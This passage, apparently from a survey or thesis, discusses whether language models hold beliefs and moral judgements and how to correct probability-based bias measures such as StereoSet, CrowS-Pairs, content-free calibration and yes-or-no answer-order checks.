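One weak point is the inference from how developers trained a base model to what its states are. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, criticise a similar inference, that models cannot know anything because they only predict sequences. They object that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy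 of Language Models*, likewise warn against treating an account of what a model learned from as a full description of what it does.

Hofweber and colleagues could reply that they are interested in what a model's states are supposed to do, not what they actually do. But the comparison with evolution is a problem for this reply too. If a history of selection sets the standard for a state, it is unclear why human beliefs should aim at truth rather than reproduction. And if it is enough for human beliefs to track the truth as a means to something else, we need a reason to demand more of a base model.

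A more serious problem for moral claims is that human raters reward what they think is true, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this for claims in general. It often matters little for facts, because a rater can look up the capital of France, and ratings of many such answers will favour true ones. But no reference book settles whether eating meat is wrong, and a rater who gives a high score to "yes, it is wrong" may be rewarding agreement, tact or compliance with the developer's guidelines. The paper does not discuss moral claims, and its argument applies to them only with the extra premise that the states training has tied to truth on factual questions also produce the model's moral answers.

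The ratio is also less trustworthy on moral questions. Like any renormalised score, it can rest on a small part of the model's probability, and a model may nearly always answer a moral question with something like "people disagree about this". Calling such a model 60% confident would ignore its usual response. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their rule to what they call revealed belief, the belief a model shows in its answers. The rule would fail for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs. It could also fail, without any intention to deceive, for a model trained to stay neutral on controversial topics.

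Finally, incoherence is hard to interpret. A model that contradicts itself about meat might have irrational beliefs, or it might have learned accurately from texts that contradict one another. To separate these explanations, Hofweber, Hase and others trained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this as a largely favourable sign for the influence of rational norms, but we would expect the same result from a model that only forecasts text.

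### Beliefs as predictions of behaviour

A different approach ignores training and considers how well beliefs predict what a system does. Interpretationists such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that those beliefs and desires would make rational. Dispositionalism identifies a belief with a tendency to act as if something were the case. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the narrow form of dispositionalism differs from interpretationism mainly in emphasis, because both depend on how an agent would act.

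Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They define a system as having certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This has the advantage of treating people and machines alike. We attribute beliefs to other people without examining their brains, and the definition doesn't require a model to be conscious or to work like a brain inside.

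By this standard, a probability of 0.6 for "wrong" shows very little on its own. If a model believes that eating meat is wrong and wants to help people act well, it should tend to suggest vegetarian dishes when asked for dinner ideas and mention the animals when asked about the drawbacks of opening a steakhouse. If it does neither, the belief predicts its behaviour badly, even if the model gives "wrong" a high probability.

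Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that ordinary conversation already provides enough evidence that a language model has beliefs and intentions. People naturally describe a chatbot as answering a question, and answering requires beliefs and intentions, so the model has them. This follows only if the description is literally true. People also say that a search engine answers questions, and few would infer that it has intentions.

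Interpretationism needs some limit on which beliefs can be attributed, because almost any behaviour makes sense given strange enough beliefs. For example, a model that always picks the first option could count as believing that the first option is always best. Wilder argues in a blog post that attributing beliefs is useful only relative to a standard of what a rational agent ought to believe, given its information. Predictable behaviour is not enough to justify attributing beliefs either, since we can predict what a clock will do without attributing any to it.

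### Testing whether attributed beliefs predict decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

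Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, with the answer as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for the disease. Twelve of these 13 described the stakes in one of three equivalent ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 1/3. Another stated that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. Another offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. An agent trying to maximise its average result should act at the same level of confidence in all three.

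The researchers assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and related it to each decision by a simple formula:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z, with b greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The values of a and b can differ between prompts, but b is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

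For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference to the predictions, so one degree of belief per case was enough. Predictions for the best models also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the areas and tested it on the third.

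Weaker models were also more sensitive to how a prompt described the stakes. When the prompt presented the decision as a bet, they often acted only at a higher degree of belief. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder then checked how much of the belief a single answer could capture. For the best models, the numerical probability they stated had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined, though it was a noticeably worse measure for weaker models. This counts against Keeling and Street's pessimism about reported confidence, because a report can be partly random and still be a good measurement if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. But Smolin and Wilder claim only that beliefs are a useful description of the models' behaviour, not that they are real mental causes, which is what concerns Keeling and Street.

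The study did not test next-token probabilities, so the result does not extend to them. The researchers prompted the models to reason before answering. In a further experiment with two models, they took 30 cases from each area, sampled five lines of reasoning per case, and sampled five probability estimates after each line. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. A probability read immediately after the question would miss any belief that forms during the reasoning.

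None of the questions were moral, and a moral version would need a different design. In the kidney cases, the researchers could specify how bad a mistake would be, which separated the model's confidence from the stakes. In a question about eating meat, the model has to judge how bad the act is as part of its answer. A model that refuses to recommend steak might be very confident that eating meat is slightly wrong, or slightly confident that it is terribly wrong. A moral version would therefore need at least two hidden numbers, one for the model's confidence and one for how wrong it judges the act to be. The lack of agreed moral answers would be less of an obstacle, because the main test compares a model's answers with its own decisions, not with the truth.

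### Transmitting attitudes without having them

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine one such view, which they call bibliotechnism. It treats a language model as a cultural technology, like a printing press or a photocopier, that transmits content created by people. If 600 of a library's 1,000 books about meat condemn eating it, many of the authors think eating meat is wrong, but the library is not 60% confident of this, because it has no opinion.

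An obvious objection is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. They think a harder problem is "novel reference", where a model introduces a new name for something new. No earlier author used the name for that thing, so it is hard to see where its meaning could have come from. One solution, which interpretationists can accept, is that the model itself intends to refer to the thing.

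Even so, novel reference would not show that models make moral judgements. A model might have the simple intentions needed to name something and still only pass on what people have written about meat. A more relevant test is whether the model applies a view about meat consistently in situations its sources never discussed. The bibliotechnist can respond that a model could also copy consistency from consistent authors. The remaining question is whether a belief would explain anything about the model's behaviour that copying does not.

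### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's internal states. They consider behaviour a poor guide, partly because the usual incentives for honesty don't work on a model, which cannot collect the winnings from a bet and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the behaviour of capable models is more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein consider it. But researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internal states, which they can hardly do with people.

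Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to some degree. The first is accuracy, which requires the state to distinguish true sentences from false ones on settled questions. The second is coherence, which requires it to give a rephrased sentence the same verdict and a negated sentence the opposite one. In an earlier study, they had retested probes that identified true sentences about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found only something that usually accompanied truth in the original sentences.

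The third criterion, uniformity, is that the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects. Evidence on this is mixed, since other researchers have found that even positive and negative statements about cities may need different readings. The fourth, use, is that the model should draw on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's internal verdict on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommended going out in the rain with a newspaper, it would have been using that verdict.

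The criteria are hard to apply to moral claims because testing accuracy requires questions with known answers. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims such as "humans have free will" from the test, and "eating meat is wrong" would have to be excluded for the same reason. A researcher could instead identify a state that tracks truth on factual questions and rely on uniformity to apply it to moral ones.

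But Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that other properties coincide with truth on settled questions, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. The two properties coincide for the claim that Paris is in France, but they may differ for claims about the ethics of eating meat. A probe trained on facts could therefore detect the model's internal forecast of majority opinion, which would look like the model's own moral belief.

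A next-token probability cannot itself meet the criterion of use, because it is an output of the model's computation, not a state that the computation draws on. At most, it is evidence of such a state. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile to work without evidence from behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong reasons to think that models represent things, but consider it debatable whether these representations amount to full beliefs, partly because the models' answers vary so much with the prompt.

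### What a moral judgement is

So far, this section has discussed what it takes for a model to have a belief, but philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements are beliefs. Cognitivists think that "Eating meat is wrong" describes how things are and can be true or false, and that making the judgement means believing the description. Non-cognitivists think that the judgement is mainly another kind of attitude, such as disapproval or a commitment not to eat meat, and that the sentence expresses this attitude much as booing expresses dislike of a performance.

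Cognitivism allows the credence reading. A model could be 60% confident that eating meat is wrong in the same sense that it could be 60% confident that a patient has kidney disease, and the requirements for having a credence would be the same. Severity would be part of the content of the model's belief, for example that eating meat is worse than lying. The probability of "wrong" would then not measure severity, so a study would need to ask the model how bad the act is or have it compare the act with others.

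Even if cognitivism is true, training a model for truth might not give it the moral beliefs people expect. Error theorists are cognitivists who think that nothing is right or wrong, so every claim that something is wrong is false. If they are right, a model trained perfectly for truth would have a credence near 0 in both "Eating meat is wrong" and "Torture is wrong".

On a simple non-cognitivist view, there is no moral proposition for the model to be 60% confident in. Joyce's argument for coherent credences does not apply either, because it relies on measuring how far credences are from the truth. The number 0.6 could still indicate how strongly the model disapproves of eating meat, but only if the model has a state that works like disapproval and influences its behaviour. Training that rewards some kinds of conduct and penalises others is more likely to create such a state than training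 for truthfulness. The best evidence for it would be how the model behaves when nobody has asked for a moral verdict, such as whether it warns people, refuses or recommends something else.

Non-cognitivists also have trouble explaining moral uncertainty, though they have offered various replies. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgements vary both in how confident a person is and in how much they think the matter is important, whereas a desire varies only in strength. Any study that tries to measure both confidence and severity with a single probability has the same problem.

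The forecast and word readings are compatible with both views, because they don't attribute a moral judgement to the model. A forecast could be evidence about morality if "wrong" meant something like "disapproved of by most people in this society". But predicting what a society disapproves of is not the same as disapproving of it, since an anthropologist can predict this accurately while rejecting the society's morals.

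### What a study would have to show

These theories disagree about what a judgement is, but they share several testable requirements. A score has to depend on the claim and not on its wording. "Eating meat is wrong" and "It is immoral to eat meat" should get similar scores, and if those scores indicate agreement, the score for "There is nothing wrong with eating meat" should indicate disagreement.

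The score should also be consistent with the model's other judgements. If eating meat is always wrong, then eating beef is wrong, so a model should be at least as confident in the second claim as in the first. A non-cognitivist can require something similar of attitudes, since it would be inconsistent to disapprove of eating any meat but approve of eating beef. A single probability cannot meet this requirement, because there is no other judgement to compare it with.

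The attributed judgement must also help to explain what the model does better than other explanations can. If a model discourages eating meat only when the prompt suggests a vegan author, predicting what that author would write explains its behaviour at least as well as a belief of its own. A judgement becomes the better explanation if the model also takes animals into account when it plans menus or gives business advice, and the prompt gives no hint about who is speaking.

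Finally, a study has to specify whether the judgement is supposed to belong to the underlying model, the assistant character, or the model in one conversation after a particular line of reasoning. The score then has to remain stable across the conditions in which that holder is supposed to be the same. If the score varies between two conversations, that is evidence against a belief held by the model as a whole, but the model could still hold a different belief in each conversation.

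## Word frequency and the comparison with a swapped group

A model can appear to favour a stereotype because the stereotypical word is common, or because it gives one group higher probabilities in almost every sentence. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotypes in language models, each control for only one of these causes.

### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score a model

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) paid online workers in the United States to write test items about 321 terms for social groups, covering gender, race, religion and profession. In one half of the test, each item is a sentence with a blank and three words to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotypical word is "soft", the anti-stereotypical word is "determined" and the unrelated word is "fish". Five other workers classified the options, and the researchers kept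 the 83% of items on which at least three of the five agreed.

The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. Nadeem and colleagues treat 50% as ideal, on the grounds that an unbiased model should have no overall preference. A model that can't tell words apart would also score 50%, so the test includes the unrelated words. A second score, for language ability, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful word above the unrelated one. The researchers combine the two:

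combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A model that chooses at random gets 50, and one that always chooses the stereotype gets 0. This design covers more stereotypes in more natural language than earlier tests, which put single words into artificial sentences such as "This is a man".

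Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, objected that StereoSet compares the probabilities of different words, so a word can win by being common. In their test, workers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then copied it, changing only the words that identify the group. One pair is "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". There are 1,508 pairs on nine kinds of bias. The score uses only the words that the two sentences share:

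sentence score = sum of log P(shared word | all other words in the sentence)

The researchers hide one shared word at a time, have the model fill it in, and add up the results. They never score the group words, so it doesn't matter that "John" is a more common name than "Shaniqua". The final figure is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher, again with 50% as the ideal. Three fill-in-the-blank models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%.

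The difference between the two designs is easiest to see with four invented probabilities.

| Prompt | P("weak") | P("strong") |
|---|---|---|
| "Women are" | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| "Men are" | 0.018 | 0.010 |

StereoSet would use only the top row and count the item as stereotypical because 0.020 is greater than 0.010, regardless of the probabilities for men. CrowS-Pairs would use only the "weak" column, where 0.020 is greater than 0.018. Using a single column avoids comparing a common word with a rare one, but the model might give almost any adjective a higher probability after "Women are" than after "Men are".

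### Swapping the group in StereoSet

Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, filled in the missing row. They replaced StereoSet's percentage with a score for each item, which they call ss:

ss = log P(stereotypical word) − log P(anti-stereotypical word)

A positive ss means that StereoSet would count the item as stereotypical. Each item has a control that swaps the group, so "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" becomes "Boys tend to be more soft than girls". If the original score reflects a stereotype about girls, the preference for "soft" should weaken or disappear in the control.

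The researchers swapped the gender items by hand and kept 250 of the 254. Many of these were about age, with words such as "schoolgirl" or "grandfather", so they also made a filtered set of 147 items that were clearly about gender. For race and profession, they replaced the group in each item with ten others chosen at random. This is a rougher control because a random replacement can carry the same stereotype, as it might if Sudan replaced Ethiopia.

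The main English results are for RoBERTa-base, a small fill-in-the-blank model.

| Items | Mean ss, original | Mean ss, swapped | Items with positive ss, original | Items with positive ss, swapped | Correlation | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.66 | 71% | 64% | 0.95 | 39% |
| Gender, filtered | 0.73 | 0.51 | 68% | 60% | 0.96 | 35% |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.28 | 61% | 58% | 0.92 | 43% |
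| Profession | 0.57 | 0.32 | 64% | 58% | 0.88 | 30% |

The model is also biased against the control groups by StereoSet's standard. Of the items with a positive score, 30% to 43% were false positives, which StereoSet counts as stereotypical even though the model favours the same word more strongly for the control group.

In the 2024 letter, Pikuliak takes the correlation of 0.95 for gender as a sign that the group a sentence is about has little effect on the models' scores. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because it would be exactly 1 if swapping the group lowered every score by the same amount, however large. It does show that the words and the sentence account for most of the difference between items. The effect of the group appears in the averages, which for gender drop from 0.84 to 0.66.

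To see whether common words were responsible, Pikuliak and colleagues compared ss with how often each word appears in Google's collection of scanned books. The more common the stereotypical word was relative to its alternative, the higher the score tended to be. The correlations were 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Squaring them shows that frequency accounts for only 8% to 17% of the variation in scores. The true share may be higher, because books are an imperfect guide to the text a model learned from. But frequency is clearly not the only reason the scores are similar; another is that some words suit a sentence better than others, whoever it describes.

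Even a modest effect of word frequency is a problem for a test of attitudes. As Pikuliak points out, replacing a word with a rarer or more common synonym could change the result without changing the opinion expressed.

### Changing the trait in CrowS-Pairs

CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, so its control has to change the trait. Pikuliak and colleagues did this in two ways for the gender items. In 66 pairs, they reversed the meaning with a negation or an obvious opposite, such as changing "are weak" to "aren't weak". In 65 pairs, they replaced an important word to reverse the stereotype, for example changing "Women can't drive" to "Women can't cook". A model that favours the original sentence because of the stereotype should not favour the changed one in the same way.

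The difference between the two sentence scores in a pair is called cs. When the control pairs were made by negation, their cs values correlated with those of the original pairs at 0.87, and RoBERTa-base favoured the sentence about women in 61% of the original pairs and 63% of the negated ones. When the control pairs used opposite traits, the correlation was 0.76, and the model favoured the sentence about women in 58% of the original pairs and 48% of the controls. The fall from 58% to 48% is in the direction a stereotype would predict, but with so few pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points.

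The negation result may mean that the model favoured the sentences for reasons unrelated to the stereotype, or that it processed "not" badly, a weakness earlier research had found in models this small. Opposite traits are therefore the better control for such models.

Adding up the probabilities of all the shared words also brings in noise from commas and conjunctions. Pikuliak and colleagues tried a narrower score, csk, which uses only the word that carries the trait:

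csk = log P(word | original group) − log P(word | control group)

On the StereoSet gender items, this lowered the correlation between original and control pairs from 0.52 to 0.14. On average, RoBERTa-base gave stereotypical words a higher probability for the stereotyped group (mean csk 0.086) and anti-stereotypical words a higher probability for the other group (mean csk −0.099). Neither word frequency nor a general preference for one group would produce this reversal.

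### The corrected score

The score that Pikuliak and colleagues recommend uses all four probabilities. It subtracts the control group's ss from the original group's:

f = ss(original group) − ss(control group)

In the example with "weak" and "strong", ss is log(0.020 / 0.010) = 0.69 for women and log(0.018 / 0.010) = 0.59 for men, so f is about 0.10. StereoSet would report that "weak" is twice as probable as "strong" for women. The control shows that "weak" is also 1.8 times as probable as "strong" for men, so only a factor of about 1.11 is specific to women.

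The subtraction works because it cancels anything that affects a word equally for both groups. Suppose the log-probability of a word after a group is a sum of three parts:

log P(word | group) = word effect + group effect + effect of the pairing

The word effect covers frequency, and the group effect covers any general tendency to give adjectives more probability after "Women are". Calculating ss removes the group effect but leaves the difference between the two word effects, while csk removes the word effect but leaves the difference between the two group effects. Subtracting one ss from the other, or one csk from the other, gives the same f, which contains only the effect of pairing this group with this word.

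For RoBERTa-base, mean f was 0.18 for gender, 0.22 for the filtered gender items, 0.095 for race and 0.25 for profession. All four were statistically distinguishable from zero. The control removed between 56% and 79% of the original lean. For gender, the stereotypical word was typically 2.3 times as probable as its alternative without the control and 1.2 times as probable with it.

The strong correlation between original and swapped scores makes f more precise. Most of the variation between items is common to both versions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. For the gender items, the margin of error is 0.19 for mean ss and 0.065 for mean f.

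The correction also changes which items count as stereotypical. On gender, f and ss had the same sign for 56% of the items, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. StereoSet correctly detected some stereotypical lean on average, but it was a poor guide to which stereotypes the model had learned.

The researchers also wrote 142 sets of four sentences in Slovak about the stereotype that men are more competent than women. A Slovak model had a mean ss of 0.76 for the original group and 0.73 for the swapped one. Its mean f was 0.035, with a margin of error of 0.04, which is too uncertain to establish a bias in either direction. StereoSet's method would have classified 81% of the items as stereotypical.

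### What the corrected score leaves open

Two words are a tiny sample of what a model could write. In the example, "weak" and "strong" receive 3% of the probability after "Women are". The model might give "fragile" a much higher probability for women and "feeble" a much higher one for men, but f would include neither. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that researchers would need the total probability of all stereotypical, neutral and anti-stereotypical words, but did not find a way to measure it.

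They also question why 50% should be the neutral point. We would not call a person unbiased for agreeing with half of the sexist statements they read. The right figure depends on what each statement is compared with. Between "All women are stupid" and "All women are people", an unbiased model should never prefer the first. Zero is easier to defend as the neutral value of f, because it means that the model treats both groups alike, but a model that insulted men and women at the same rate could also score zero.

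Because f is a difference, it also does not show which group the model treats unusually. The same positive value could come from a high probability of "weak" for women or a low one for men.

Small changes in grammar can matter too. When the researchers changed Slovak sentences of the form "Women don't know how to" from the present tense to the past, the result often flipped. They describe this as an informal observation and give no rate. Still, a judgement about women's abilities should not normally depend on the tense, so it is risky to draw conclusions from a single set of four sentences.

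Subtraction cannot correct for a model's poor grasp of rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle rare words, reports that performance declined sharply from frequent words to rare ones. If a model has barely learned what a word means, it may treat the word alike for every group, and f would then be near zero because of ignorance rather than fairness.

Pikuliak and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use existing word-filling tests to measure bias, and should prefer tests of what models do in applications. They add that their results do not show that models are free of gender bias, or even that the bias is smaller than people thought.

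### Correcting with a content-free prompt

Many moral questions have no group to swap. If a model gives "wrong" a high probability after "Lying to a friend is", a researcher needs another way to estimate how much of that probability the word would get anyway. One option is to replace "Lying to a friend" with an empty placeholder.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed this method for classification with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. A typical prompt contained a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", then an unlabelled one, and the model's next word was its classification. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common words. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and a label's frequency in ordinary text correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it. It also favoured labels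 that appeared often or late in the prompt, which is a separate problem of answer order.

To measure the combined effect, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased classifier should then be evenly split, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by the one it received for the empty input:

corrected score of a label = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A")

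In matrix form, the researchers multiply the label probabilities by W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, where p_cf contains the label probabilities for the content-free input. Suppose a review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by the content-free probabilities gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the classification changes to "Negative". The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

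The choice of empty input affects the result. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues averaged three inputs to reduce this dependence. A study of moral views has no right answers against which a researcher could check the choice, as is possible in classification.

An input meant to be empty can also have content. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, looked at tasks in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards answering yes, apparently because the two texts matched. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) had proposed using random words from the test questions instead of "N/A", but Zhou and colleagues found that this failed on the same task, perhaps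 because the model picked up accidental connections between the words.

Their own solution uses real questions. It averages each answer's probability over the whole set and measures how far each question departs from that average:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log(average P(answer) over all questions)

This correction works well for classification but could erase a real political lean. Suppose every statement in a questionnaire is left-wing and a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.8 for each one. The average is then 0.8, so the correction would make the model look neutral on every question. To avoid this, a researcher would have to reverse half of the statements, so that consistently left-wing answers would be split between "agree" and "disagree".

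The content-free method similarly assumes that an even split is the correct response to an empty question. Most everyday actions are morally acceptable, so someone asked whether an unspecified action is acceptable could reasonably lean towards "yes". Correcting for that lean would remove part of their moral outlook along with any bias towards the word "yes".

*TriCalRAG* (2026), which tests language models on diagnosing faults in computer systems, used both methods to check whether a bias towards certain labels could explain very lopsided predictions. The same check is useful in studies of values, because a finding that holds with and without the correction does not depend on the correction's assumptions.

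### Competing wordings

An answer can also lose probability to other ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a model will give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath", even if the model gives a high total probability to words for a bath.

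Their correction divides an answer's probability by its probability after a short, neutral lead-in from the same kind of text:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | lead-in)

The logarithm of this ratio is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. For "The bar closed because", the lead-in is just "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3am", although bars usually close at a fixed time. After the correction, "it was 3am" scored higher. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%.

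The correction lowered accuracy on other tests. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correct answers there are often stock phrases, which are probable even without the question. The correction removes this information. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 57.6% to 53.5% for the same reason, since the wrong endings there are often strange even without the passage they follow. The method works best when an answer's general probability is unrelated to whether it is right.

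This condition may fail for moral words. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) that the correction penalises an answer that a model treats as correct for many questions. A model with strict moral views might give "wrong" a high probability after almost any description of an action. If "wrong" is also probable after the lead-in alone, dividing by that probability would make the model seem more lenient than it is.

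Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when competing wordings can be ignored. They cannot change which answer wins if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two:

1 − total P(listed answers) < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other wordings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. But if "weak" has a probability of 0.020 and "strong" 0.010, that leaves 0.97 for other words, and synonyms of "strong" could easily reverse the gap of 0.010.

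Listing the options in the prompt usually solves this problem. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from the instruction-tuned models in the study. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options, so it is more useful for sentence completions than for questionnaires.

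For stereotypes, if "Men are" is the lead-in used to correct "Women are", the log of the corrected score for "weak" minus the log of the corrected score for "strong" is exactly f. A researcher could also correct both groups against "People are". If "weak" is 1.6 times as probable as "strong" for people in general, the ratios of 2 for women and 1.8 for men show that both groups lean towards "weak" relative to that default, which f alone would not show.

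### Current models

The experiments so far used models that are now several generations old, but StereoSet is still in use. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes it as enabling a controlled evaluation of bias. StereoSet's control is the unrelated word, which tests the model's language ability, not whether it treats another group differently.

In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that newer models need the same comparison. They tested nine models from five families, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, on 158 to 194 stereotypes in each of English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. They first compared two groups on one trait, as csk does, using the average log-probability per token to avoid penalising longer phrases. Then they repeated the comparison with the opposite trait.

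For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a base model, the results for mathematics were as follows.

| Trait | Boys | Girls | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

A researcher would conclude from the first row alone that the model associates girls with being good at mathematics, and from the second alone that it associates them with being bad at it. The contradiction arises because both phrases are more probable after "Girls". Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, a small lean towards the stereotype that boys are better. Between 17% and 30% of stereotypes had this kind of contradiction, depending on the model and language.

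Stepanova and colleagues call this difference of differences B, and it has the same form as f. It is useful for a single stereotype, but positive and negative values cancel when a researcher averages over many. They therefore add a measure of strength without direction. For each group, it converts the two average log-probabilities into a share for the original trait:

q = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y))

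Here x is the value for the original trait and y is the value for its opposite. In the example, q is about 0.53 for boys and 0.49 for girls. The mutual information between group and trait measures how much knowing the group helps to predict which of the two traits comes next. It is 0 if q is the same for every group, and with two groups it can reach 1 bit. In this example it is about 0.001 bits, so the group makes almost no difference to the choice between the two phrases.

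The researchers also reworded each stereotype in ten ways on average and found that both measures were only moderately robust to the rewording. The measures still compare only two continuations at a time, so they leave out the rest of the vocabulary. Because mutual information doesn't show the direction of an association, a model that reversed every stereotype could score as high as one that repeated them.

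Word frequency does not explain every association in recent work. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), the main estimate across 2,924 items was −0.194 after adjusting for word frequency and −0.187 after also adjusting for word length. When the researchers divided the items into five groups by frequency, the association appeared at a similar size in all five, between −0.155 and −0.246, so it did not come only from common words.

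Newer tests also choose their comparison sentences more carefully. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) contains 1,007 sets of Ukrainian sentences about veterans and internally displaced people. A language model generated the sentences, annotators reviewed them, and the researchers revised some of them. Each set contains a stereotype, a sentence that counters it, and a sentence about the same group in an unrelated everyday situation. Unlike "fish" in StereoSet, the unrelated sentence makes sense, so the comparison is meaningful. Four of the six models preferred the stereotypical Ukrainian sentences for at least one group, most strongly for displaced people. In English, the scores were mostly balanced. The English sentences are machine translations of the Ukrainian ones, so they express the same stereotypes and differ only in language and wording.

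## Answer order, labels and yes-or-no wording

Suppose a researcher describes a case in which someone could steal medicine to save a stranger's life, then asks a model, "Do you approve of stealing the medicine? Answer yes or no." The model answers "no". It may judge the theft to be wrong, but it may also favour the word "no", or whichever option comes last. Each of these would raise the probability of "no", so the researcher cannot tell which one explains the answer, even from the exact probability.

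Asking the same question a hundred times doesn't help, because the wording and answer order stay the same. The researcher has to change the form of the question while keeping the moral issue the same.

### Asking the question both ways

The simplest change is to reverse the question so that "no" expresses support for the action. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, compares the probability of supporting the action when the supportive answer is "yes" (p+) with the probability when it is "no" (p−).

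| Question | Answer that supports stealing | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve of stealing the medicine?" | "yes" | p+ = 0.30 |
| "Do you oppose stealing the medicine?" | "no" | p− = 0.80 |

The stance z and the bias b are:

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

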